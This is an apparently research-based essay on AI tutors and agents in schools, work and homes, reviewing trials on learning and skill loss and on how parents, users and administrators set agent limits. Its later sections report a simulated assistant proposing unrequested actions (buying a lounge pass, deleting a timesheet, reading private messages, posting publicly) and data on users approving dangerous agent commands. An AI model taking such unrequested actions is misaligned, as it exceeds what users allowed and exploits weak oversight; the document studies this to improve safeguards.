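Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked through it with Gemini, and the class discussed it afterwards. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. On a test that an outside company designed and ran, the classrooms using Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations over the others.

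The true effect could be from almost nothing (0.03 SD) to about 0.49 SD. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Google was testing its own product, and the control classrooms carried on with normal lessons, so the trial can't separate Gemini's effect from the effects of new devices, pair work and a more structured lesson.

The gains were smaller in Tennessee, where *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied a program in 18 middle schools. The program gave pupils who were behind in maths daily sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, withholds answers and asks questions. Over two school years, whole grades within each school either got the program or continued with their usual remedial lessons. The program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what other research would predict from Khan Academy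 without the tutor.

Pupils hardly used the tutor. Nearly all of them tried it, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one or two words or a click on a suggested prompt. The trial is therefore much better evidence of how little help pupils ask for when a tutor won't give them the answer than of what happens when they do ask.

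The largest trial is also the most encouraging. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed the AI for their own courses, with about 7,200 students in 55 classes. They built practice tutors, simulations and role-plays, and most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. Some classes got the AI at once and others a term later. Scores on exams without AI, most of them supervised and on paper, rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 SD when they compared students. The courses were in applied subjects such as statistics and forecasting, so the result may not carry over to essays. The trial was also too small to show which designs worked.

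#### The university tutor that seemed to lower grades

By contrast, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports lower grades with an AI assistant in a trial of 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The university wanted to test the assistant before giving it to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Half of 30 instructors added it to their courses. Where instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant, and students participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

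The assistant is hard to blame for the drop because few students used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If users alone accounted for the 0.29 SD drop, each would have lost nearly 2 SD on average, enough to take a middling student to around the bottom 3% of the class. Occasional chatbot use can't plausibly have so large an effect. Access to the assistant might have changed how some instructors taught, but with only 30 instructors, the two groups may simply have differed in teaching or marking.

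The assistant gave direct answers by default. Instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode, but only two had it in that mode at the end of the term. The trial therefore did not test a tutor that withholds answers, whatever the cause of the lower grades.

### Who does the thinking

The averages don't show the difference between learners who have AI explain things and those who have it do the task. Contractor and Reyes measured both. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay. Some could use any AI tool, and the others could use none.

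The students with AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the later result is less certain. Nobody could use AI on either test. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain concepts. But about 9% had it do the work, and graders rated their essays 1.5 SD above those of students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote on the same topic unaided, these students had lost that lead and scored slightly below the others.

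This is the closest these trials come to the 13-year-old's history essay, but the comparison is based on a few students who chose to use AI that way and may already have cared less about the topic.

Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, in which some learners got a tutoring prompt, written guidance or a requirement to take notes, while others used the same tool more freely. Steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD in four of the experiments and made no clear difference in the other two. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports trials with 1,222 people, in which AI help improved their work at the time but lowered their scores by about 0.42 SD once it was removed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the loss was concentrated among people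 who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

But tighter limits don't always help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor they could open only after reading for a while, or with the tutor available throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. The students could earn money for doing well on the exam, so they had less reason to let the tutor do the work than a pupil who wants a free evening.

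Time may explain part of the difference between studies. Contractor and Reyes fixed the time at 35 minutes, and most students used all of it whether or not they had AI. At home, people usually hand an essay to AI so they can do something else. A study of nearly 27,000 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18 suggests that this can reduce learning. According to a summary by ZURB, a design company, pupils who used AI cut their homework time from 64 minutes to 45 and their homework marks rose by 18%, but they scored 20% lower on monthly exams than pupils who didn't use it. Contractor and Reyes add that the loss was concentrated among the fastest finishers. Pupils who used AI but took as long as the others scored the same. The pupils weren't assigned to work quickly or slowly, so some of the fast finishers may already have been the least interested.

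Access to AI doesn't harm learners on average. Contractor and Reyes put the mean effect in 14 other experiments at 0.19 SD in AI's favour, and *Course design in the age of AI* (2026) cites a study that found no effect of access on high-school test scores. The evidence therefore doesn't support banning every use of AI to protect learning, though the case for a rule against having AI produce the work is much stronger.

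### Skill at work

Employers have good reason to want their staff to use AI. In one trial that Fournier and Łodzikowski describe, professionals finished ordinary writing tasks about 37% faster with AI, and the quality of their work improved. But experienced programmers working on real projects took 19% longer with the tools of early 2025. Coding agents have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to how today's agents perform.

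These studies measured output while people had access to AI. Fewer studies have examined whether workers become better or worse at the job.

#### Programmers

In Anthropic's experiment *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a large effect of about 0.74 SD, and saved no significant time. As in the student trials, scores varied with how people used the assistant. Programmers who asked it to explain its code did better than those who had it write the code or kept sending it their errors to fix. But they chose their own approach, so the approach may not explain the difference, and the quiz came right after the task, so it didn't measure long-term learning. The tool was a chat assistant, and Anthropic expected agents that write and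 run code themselves to have a larger effect.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covered a longer period, following 10,419 people on Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill. It found no such link among those who had also appeared in elite contests. This is a correlation in practice records, and people may have turned to AI because they were losing interest.

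#### Doctors

Even experienced professionals can lose a skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied specialists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

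The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so different patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the fall. The AI did far less than an agent does, since the doctor still held the instrument and made the decisions. If the fall is real, even partial help can weaken a skill that people already have.

#### Support staff, lawyers and teachers

Other workers seem to learn from AI. The customer support assistant raised output most for newer staff, who were still somewhat better at the job when it was unavailable. Contractor and Reyes describe a study in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

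When a teacher delegates work to an agent, pupils may bear the loss. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a randomised trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Pupils were less motivated when their teachers had AI, and pupils of weaker teachers scored lower. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the high-school maths trial, said teachers may be using AI to replace their own work "with very minimal interaction", resulting in poor materials. The study is still a draft, but it gives some reason to doubt that a teacher's agent can safely be on by default just because the teacher isn't the one learning. Writing a lesson plan may be part of how a teacher prepares to teach, whereas a timesheet matters only as a finished form.

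### Do novices at work resemble pupils?

New employees resemble pupils in one important way. Neither group knows enough to check what the AI produces, and both are supposed to learn from doing the task. The junior patent lawyers and the ordinary Codeforces users fit this comparison. So do Anthropic's programmers, who were professionals but new to the library they were using. Inexperience with the material therefore seems to matter more than age.

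The customer support staff fit this pattern less well, because they were novices too and appear to have learned. One likely reason is that the assistant suggested replies while they dealt with real customers, so many times a day they saw a good answer, used it and found out whether it worked. A pupil who submits an AI-written essay on the causes of a war gets one mark back a week later and may never return to the topic.

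Employees can also make up missed learning more easily than pupils. If the new employee can't explain her third monthly report, her manager will probably notice and can have her write the fourth. A pupil who skips fractions will struggle with algebra the following year, and her new teacher may not know why.

Delegating work to an agent may be worthwhile at work but not at school, even if the employee and the pupil lose the same amount of skill, because the company needs the employee's report and nobody needs the pupil's essay.

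Unaided tests still measure something important, even if neither the pupil nor the employee will have to work without AI. If an agent will always write the report, the company may not care whether its employee could. But she still has to notice when the figures are wrong, and the adenomas that doctors missed show that having a person check isn't enough if the skill of checking has faded. For pupils, we could dismiss unaided tests only if we already knew which skills a 13-year-old can do without at 30.

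### From chatbots to agents

The evidence on agents is indirect. None of these trials tested an agent that opens a learning platform, does the assignments and submits them, and nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of one.

The best guess is that a pupil learns no more from an assignment finished by an agent than from one finished by a chatbot. A pupil who copies from a chatbot has to find the question, paste it in and move the answer across, and may read some of it along the way, whereas one who tells an agent to "finish everything due by Friday" may never learn what the questions were. In the chatbot studies, learning suffered most among people who asked for solutions, and an agent given that instruction supplies only solutions.

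The size of the loss is much harder to guess. An agent might do whole assignments that the pupil would otherwise have skipped, which would change the mark but have little effect on learning. It might also take over chores such as finding files and formatting references, leaving more time for the history. *Agentivism* (2026), a paper on learning theory, proposes that delegation can preserve learning if the learner still frames the problem, sets the criteria and judges the evidence. This theory is plausible, and it would favour an agent that fetches sources and leaves the pupil to decide what to argue, but the trials above don't test it.

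They also can't show whether a particular permission helps. A tutor that withholds answers is limited differently from an agent that can't submit work, because the pupil can still paste in the agent's draft.

### A trial of different limits

A group of school districts could find out by giving classes the same agent with different permissions for one unit of history or maths. In the first group of classes, the agent would be off. In the second, it could read and explain the assignment but not write any of the answer. In the third, it could draft the work, but the pupil would have to submit it. In the fourth, it could do everything, including submitting the work. All the pupils would take the same test without AI at the end of the unit and again a few months later. If the third and fourth groups scored alike, blocking submission would do nothing for learning, and schools that rely on such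 a block would need to restrict drafting too.

Pupils have to take the test without AI because work done with AI is a poor guide to what they can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles while using AI overstated how well they later did on their own. After what happened in Turkey, it would also be hard to justify letting an agent do some pupils' work for a whole year. Classes could change settings with each unit, so that none spends long with the most permissive one.

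Two smaller studies have already used parts of this design, and either could have used an agent. An economist at UMass Amherst encouraged AI use in one section of a course, barred it in another, and found no difference in exam scores. But with 29 and 28 students, the study was probably too small to detect an effect below about 0.7 standard deviations. *The Impact of Customized AI Tutoring on Group Learning* (Brown, 2026) is a registered trial that allows AI in some practice sessions, bars it in others, and follows each with a ten-minute quiz without aids.

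A trial of agents would need many classes. Li and colleagues had 44 class-terms of exam results during their experiment but couldn't rule out an effect close to zero. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with their design would require about three times as many class-terms, and comparing four settings would require more. Pupils could also spoil the comparison by using an agent on a personal account at home, so the researchers would have to have pupils do much of the work in class, or at least ask them afterwards what they had used.

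A company could test whether only pupils learn less when an agent does the work by running the same trial on its monthly report. For three months, some new employees and some experienced ones would have an agent write the report, and the others would write it themselves. Everyone would then write a report unaided and look for errors planted in one the agent wrote. Checking the agent's report is closer to the job they will have. If the new employees did worse after delegating and the experienced ones did not, the company should base its default on experience with the task, and a trainee's agent would start with limits much like a pupil's.

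## Do parents and users set limits well when the choice is theirs?

The case for letting families and users set an agent's limits depends on whether they actually set them. A parent who never opens the settings leaves the decision to the provider. A user who tells the agent to ask before acting, then approves every request, ends up with much the same agent as someone who set no limit. Most of the evidence about parents concerns social media and phones, and the most complete experiment on agents tested adults.

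### How strongly defaults hold

People tend to keep an option that is already selected for them. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan, Elke Weber and Eric Johnson pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, according to a summary by Columbia Business School. An effect that large could raise the share of people choosing an option from about 37% to about 63%.

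The results varied a lot, and some studies found no effect. Defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the normal setting. A parent who finds the agent's browser already on in ChatGPT for Teens could easily see it as both.

The average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in a larger collection of studies on nudges. Nudges change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to either 0.12 or 0.23, depending on how the researchers treated studies with several results. The range around each corrected average started at zero, and they judged the evidence inconclusive.

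That group also includes other nudges, so the correction doesn't give a figure for defaults alone. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) gives a figure of 0.58, but it is based on only 14 estimates, and the true average could be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.00. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) conclude that there is *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. A provider's default will therefore probably matter, but these averages don't show how many parents will keep it. Parents may keep agents' defaults more often than most other defaults, since they can't change a setting they don't know about.

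### Teenagers in restricted accounts

Instagram puts all teenagers into Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact them and what they see. Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* reports that 97% of American users aged 13 to 15 have kept the restrictions. PPC Land's *Meta's 13+ content shield goes global* (2026) cites Meta as saying that nine in ten teenagers have kept a newer content setting.

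Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, and nobody under 18 can leave the content setting without it, so the 97% figure reflects that requirement as well as the strength of the default. The figure also excludes teenagers whom Meta takes for adults, and it doesn't show how many of the rest have a second account.

Staying in a restricted account protects a teenager only if the restrictions work. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) presents tests of Instagram's safety tools by a former Meta employee, academics and child-safety groups. The testers found 64% of the tools ineffective and only 17% working as Meta described, according to Molly Rose Foundation's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children*. The anti-bullying filter did not react even to the abusive phrases that Meta had used to advertise it, Daily Sabah reported. But the feature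 that makes parents approve changes to a child's settings worked. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools, and that teenagers in the accounts saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact.

A wider audit in 2026 had similar results. Researchers at New York University's Cybersafety Research Center tested whether 86 child-safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube worked as described and whether a child could realistically use them. Fifty-one failed, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. Horváth (2026) writes in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*, a Hungarian report on the audit, that 34 of these gave inadequate protection, the researchers couldn't get nine to work at all, and eight were too deep in the settings. The audit left out supervision tools that parents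 run from their own accounts. The companies largely disputed its findings, according to Duffy in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*.

In both tests, a parent who relied on the settings page would have overestimated how safe the child was. Agents' settings can mislead users in the same way, as Michael and Roesner found with Claude's "Needs approval" setting.

Regulators have started to rely on limits that teenagers can't lift themselves and on outside audits. In August, Meta (2026) announced an agreement with 52 American attorneys general, which still needs a court's approval. It would give teenagers a two-hour daily limit that only a parent could lift, and an independent auditor would test Meta's compliance every year for five years.

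### How many parents use the controls

Meta has not disclosed what share of parents use its controls, according to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022, and that few of the supervising parents had changed any settings. That month, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told US senators that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's supervision tool. The app had about 20 million teenage users in the United States.

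Parents report much higher use for controls that cover a whole device. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, an American nonprofit partly funded by technology companies, about half of parents said they used parental controls on their child's tablet, and slightly fewer on a smartphone. A parent sets up a tablet once, whereas each app's supervision tool needs its own invitation and settings. OpenAI's parental controls work like an app's, since a parent and a teenager have to link their accounts first, so the low figures for Instagram and Snapchat are probably the better guide to how many families will see the switch for the agent's browser.

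Parents who do open the controls may also misjudge which limits their child needs. The California State Assembly cites a 2023 Microsoft survey in which 74% of teenagers said they had experienced an online risk in the past year, while 62% of parents thought their child had. Teenagers also did many online activities far more often than their parents believed. An agent could leave parents even less aware, because it can act while neither the parent nor the teenager is looking at the screen.

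#### Whether the controls help

In a 2023 review of 40 studies, Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone found mixed results for parental controls. Some studies linked the controls to fewer risks, others found no difference, and some found harm, such as more conflict and less trust between parents and children. Families that already have problems may be more likely to install controls, so the controls may not have caused all of the harm.

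Researchers have tested filters for sexual content more precisely. Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash estimated in 2018, from surveys of European and British families, that between 17 and 77 households would need to use a filter to keep one teenager from seeing such material. Filters catch known sites and words, but teenagers can come across the same material in many other places. A limit on what an agent may buy should work better, because the software only has to recognise a payment.

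Teenagers who write about these controls mostly dislike them. Arup Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 reviews that children and teenagers had posted of 37 parental-control apps, and 76% gave a single star. They complained that the apps restricted too much, invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. People with a grievance are more likely to post a review, and the study appeared in 2018, so the percentage is weak evidence of what teenagers in general think now. The complaints are still useful for designing agent controls, because they concern surveillance and blanket blocking more than limits as such, and a spending cap requires neither of those.

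### An experiment with a simulated day

Yan tested what happens when adults set an agent's limits themselves. In August 2026, 113 American adults who did not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking the airport ride the user had requested. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading recent bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

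All participants first said whether the assistant should act, ask first or never act in each of eight examples. Two examples involved spending money, two sending or publishing, two deleting, and two reading private information. Each participant then used one of three designs.

- In the first, they approved or refused all 18 actions one at a time.
- In the second, an AI model reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
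- In the third, participants wrote one standing rule for each of the four kinds of action before the day began. Five harmless actions fell outside the rules and ran automatically.

Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the recipient, the amount or the data involved, and didn't recommend an answer.

| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Average time spent |
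|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 60% | 18 | 40% | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 44 | 54% | 10 | 46% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 67% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection of the three designs. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts but did not clearly save time, though they might save more over many days because people write them only once. All three designs nearly always allowed the necessary actions, so the designs that blocked more overreach did not simply block everything.

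#### Why the rules didn't protect people

Participants mostly put off deciding what to allow. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Nearly half chose "ask" for all four kinds of action.

The people who had written the rules therefore still had to decide most cases of overreach themselves. In the rules group, 35 participants faced seven cases each, for a total of 245. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced a prompt. Participants approved 133 of these, which accounted for most of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead.

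The broad categories explain part of the preference for "ask". Someone who would let the assistant pay for a taxi but not a lounge pass can't express that in a single rule about spending. Participants had given two different answers in 66 of the 140 pairs of examples, and 53 of those pairs led to an "ask" rule. But participants also chose "ask" when a firm rule would have done no harm. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two intrusions and no useful action, because nothing in the day's goals required that information. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what the day would involve, so keeping the decision open was reasonable.

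It is harder to explain why people in the rules group then said yes so often. When the agent asked to read private messages, 17 of 23 of them agreed, compared with 12 of 34 among those who approved every action. For the public post about travelling, 15 of 31 agreed, compared with 7 of 34. Part of this gap arises because people with a "never" rule had already refused, so they didn't see the prompt and weren't counted. That can't explain why the rules group blocked less overreach in total, since the total includes everything their "never" rules stopped.

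This may be because people who had just written rules felt they had dealt with safety and treated the prompts as a formality. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the group with the least protection. But Yan didn't ask them why they approved each action, so this explanation is only a guess.

Some approvals were reasonable, because Yan counted any action the task hadn't called for as overreach, even if the user liked the idea. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport, and an adult who accepts a sensible offer of travel insurance loses $12 at most. A better sign of a problem is that participants went against their earlier answers. Before the day began, they had said the assistant should never do 56 of the things it later asked them about under their "ask" rules. They approved 24 of the 56 when prompted.

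#### How far the result reaches

The participants were adults answering for themselves, so the experiment can't show how a 13-year-old would answer, or how a parent would answer for a child. They spent about 11 minutes on a simulation, with none of their own money or messages at stake. The three designs also differed in several ways, including how many prompts people saw, when they made decisions and which actions ran without their approval. The comparison therefore shows how each design performed as a whole, but can't isolate the effect of people writing their own rules.

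The groups weren't entirely random either, because Yan first assigned people at random and then recruited more for the rules group to enlarge it. Among the people who joined before the extra recruitment, the gap between writing rules and approving each action was slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them had written rules.

### What users do after hundreds of prompts

Records from programmers can show how habits change, which an 11-minute test can't. Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Anthropic studied its use in late 2025 and early 2026, the agent asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

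Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible for programmers, who can see the work and tell when it is going badly. But people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so the figures may partly reflect who stays. These users also had to turn off the prompts themselves, which suggests that people may change a default if it annoys them, even if they usually keep it.

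*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users who keep permission prompts on approve 97% of them. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people read the prompts carefully, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

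The testers were working in somebody else's test environment, where a disaster would not have affected them, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The gap is too wide for these two facts to explain fully. The decline over a session also fits an older finding, cited by Michael and Roesner, that people grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them.

Programmers write permanent rules too, but theirs are often too permissive, the opposite of the problem in Yan's experiment. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands without a prompt. Many of these rules were so broad that the agent could run almost anything. The programmers had seen hundreds of prompts and wanted them to stop, whereas Yan's participants had started using the agent only minutes earlier and were reluctant to commit themselves.

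In August, Anthropic made automatic review the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's reviewer blocks risky actions, and the agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. Yan's reviewer flagged all seven cases of overreach but couldn't block them, and the participants, who made the decision, approved nearly half. Automatic review seems to protect people mainly when the reviewer can block actions.

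People pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about the plan's quality, not its safety. Still, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) argues that users most want to judge the overall strategy. A parent could make much better use of a plan that reads "take the maths quiz, write the history essay, reply to two classmates" than of 30 separate requests to click on something.

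### Leaving the choice to each group

Few parents seem to open an app's controls, so the starting setting will usually be the final one. That is a reason to start with the agent off, or at least unable to spend, publish or contact strangers. A teenager who wants the agent will ask for it, which brings the setting to a parent's attention, whereas nobody has a reason to mention an agent that is already on. Parents who do choose should get a few firm limits that the teenager can't change alone, the kind of control that worked when testers tried it on Instagram. Asking parents to approve each action would probably wear them out within weeks.

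There is less evidence about teenagers than about any other group. Adults approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that their own rules required them to review, and 13-year-olds are unlikely to be more careful. Their care hardly matters for schoolwork, because they are confirming something they requested. Older teenagers may well learn from setting their own limits, as supporters of gradual independence expect, but the "ask" setting would teach them little if they approve everything.

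Employees are likely to see the most prompts, and may come to behave like the programmers. An employee who has approved 60 file edits by lunchtime is unlikely to notice a wrong price in a client quote. She would do better if an automatic reviewer handled routine steps and she were prompted only for things like the quote. Even then, the company shouldn't rely on her approval to prevent a serious loss, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

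Adults at home can reasonably accept more risk, since much of the money and data is theirs. They would benefit most from narrower rules than Yan's participants had. Yan suggests that software could notice when someone keeps approving messages to the same person and offer a rule that covers only that person. Someone who approves the electricity bill every month could get a similar offer, limited to that company and the usual amount. Yan also proposes a short countdown for cancelling reversible actions. Neither idea suits the bicycle sale, where a hasty approval sends a stranger to a home that other people share. The safer default there is "never", and the adult can make an exception for one buyer.

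### The study that is missing

The most useful study would follow families with teenagers through a school term as they used a real agent. Researchers would randomly assign each family one of four starting settings: the agent stays off until a parent turns it on, asks the teenager before acting, asks the parent before acting, or follows narrow rules that the parent and teenager wrote together. At the end of the term, the researchers would check which settings families had kept, how often the agent had overreached without being stopped, and whether parents were still reading the prompts. They would also need to ask the teenagers in confidence whether they had moved to another account. To test attention safely, the researchers could have the agent occasionally propose an unnecessary $12 purchase, which they would then cancel.

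Yan's experiment left open whether writing rules itself makes people less careful. A smaller experiment could settle this by showing everyone the same prompts about the same actions but having only half write rules first. If that half still approved more overreach, writing rules would be the cause.

Providers don't need an experiment to learn whether families use parental controls. OpenAI's records, for example, should show what share of teenagers' accounts are linked to a parent's, how many of those parents have ever changed an agent setting, and how often a parent or teenager unlinks the accounts.

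## Do limits set by schools and employers hold?

A district that never opens its settings keeps the provider's defaults. Blocking agents on school laptops doesn't stop pupils from using them on their phones. Companies have both problems too, but they have more ways to deal with them.

### Whether administrators choose the settings

Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers* includes a tip that many administrators "leave the default settings" and change only things like startup pages, apps and themes. Google gives no figure, and the tip covers companies as well as schools. Some of those administrators may have read the defaults and agreed with them.

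Other schools didn't know they had a decision to make. Google began adding the Gemini tab to pupils' Classroom pages on 10 August. *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes Derek Moore, chief technology officer of the Palo Alto school district in California, as saying of Google's AI changes, "It feels like we're the last to know." *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio learned of the change from a news story. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that schools normally set aside time to evaluate a new feature, but this time had to decide almost immediately.

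Even a deliberate choice can be unclear. Jiang writes that Plymouth keeps Gemini off, but a photograph with her article shows a teacher there supervising pupils using the Gemini app for the first time. Perhaps the school had turned off the Classroom tab and left the app on. A parent who asked whether the school allows Gemini could have heard yes or no.

Shortages of staff and expertise explain some of the inaction. In CoSN's 2026 survey of district technology leaders, only 7% of districts were preparing their identity and access systems for AI, which a district would need in order to give each agent its own identity and narrow access. About a quarter had no established way to check whether a new product would work with their other systems, and one respondent complained of colleagues who bought technology and "did not do any research". In an earlier poll of CoSN members, *Survey Highlights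 the Readiness, Realities and the Road Ahead for AI Usage*, 15% considered their IT staff completely unprepared for AI and 8% considered them well prepared.

Written rules are more common, but they don't change settings in the console. Estimates of how common they are vary widely. CoSN found that 79% of districts had AI guidelines, while DeJager (2026), in *84% of students use AI for homework*, reports that three in ten schools have rules on using AI for homework. A district can have guidelines for staff or data that don't cover homework, and CoSN's respondents may come from better-organised districts.

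Companies also neglect settings that would protect them. Microsoft reported in early 2022 that only 22% of customers of its sign-in service used strong authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone. In the British government's 2025 survey of cyber security, only about two in five businesses used two-factor authentication. Many of those businesses are small and have no IT department, so they are more like a small school district than a bank.

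Administrators, like parents, often keep default settings, but this inertia can also improve safety. In late 2019, Microsoft began turning on basic sign-in protections by default for new customers, and it later reported that most of them left the protections on.

### The Los Angeles tablets

In autumn 2013 the Los Angeles school district began handing out iPads, planning to give one to every pupil, and restricted what pupils could open on them. Within about a week, nearly 300 pupils at Roosevelt High School had got around the restrictions, the Los Angeles Times reported, and pupils at two other schools had done the same. The district stopped pupils at those schools from taking the tablets home.

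That restored control, but it also stopped pupils from using the tablets for homework, which was one of the reasons for buying them. Device management has improved since 2013, so the episode is poor evidence of how long today's restrictions would last. It does show that hundreds of teenagers wanted to get around the limits, and that one who succeeded could tell the rest.

### What web filters block

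Schools had to filter the web long before they had to deal with AI. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires schools that take certain federal discounts on internet access to block images that are obscene, show child sexual abuse or are harmful to minors. Nearly all American schools now filter the web, so tying a legal minimum to federal money worked in the sense that schools installed the filters.

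Many schools block far more than the law requires. The Federal Communications Commission, which administers the discounts, said in 2011 that social networks don't automatically count as harmful to minors. Still, 77% of the districts in CoSN's survey ban social media on school devices. The Markup, a news site, obtained districts' filtering records and reported in 2024 that schools had also blocked sites about suicide prevention and sex education.

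A stricter filter can block many more useful sites while adding little protection. In 2002, researchers for the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research group, tested filters that schools and libraries commonly used. At the least restrictive settings, the filters blocked 87% of pornographic sites and 1.4% of health sites. At the most restrictive, they blocked 91% of pornographic sites and 24% of health sites. Filters have changed since then, but schools still face the same trade-off.

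Agents make the trade-off harder. A filter can recognise an agent's website, but the address doesn't show whether a pupil wants the agent to find sources for a history essay or write the essay itself. A school that blocks AI as a category prevents both uses.

### Switching AI off across a district

Los Angeles enforces its current ban with Lightspeed, a filter that blocks generative AI as a category, according to SmarterArticles' *Three Years to Adopt, One Summer to Undo* (2026). The filter had been running since the start of term. At the committee meeting on 2 September, board member Nick Melvoin looked at the parents' faces and said, "I don't think it's well-publicised." Parents who don't know about a ban at school are unlikely to support it at home.

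A filter works best when AI has its own website. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes switching off generative AI across a whole district as very difficult and possibly impossible. New York is turning off AI features in products including a reading tutor used at 222 schools. Tammy Wincup, whose company Securly sells online safety services to schools, told Jiang that administrators are playing "whack-a-mole" with Gemini because it appears on so many platforms. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but both cities' experience supports her.

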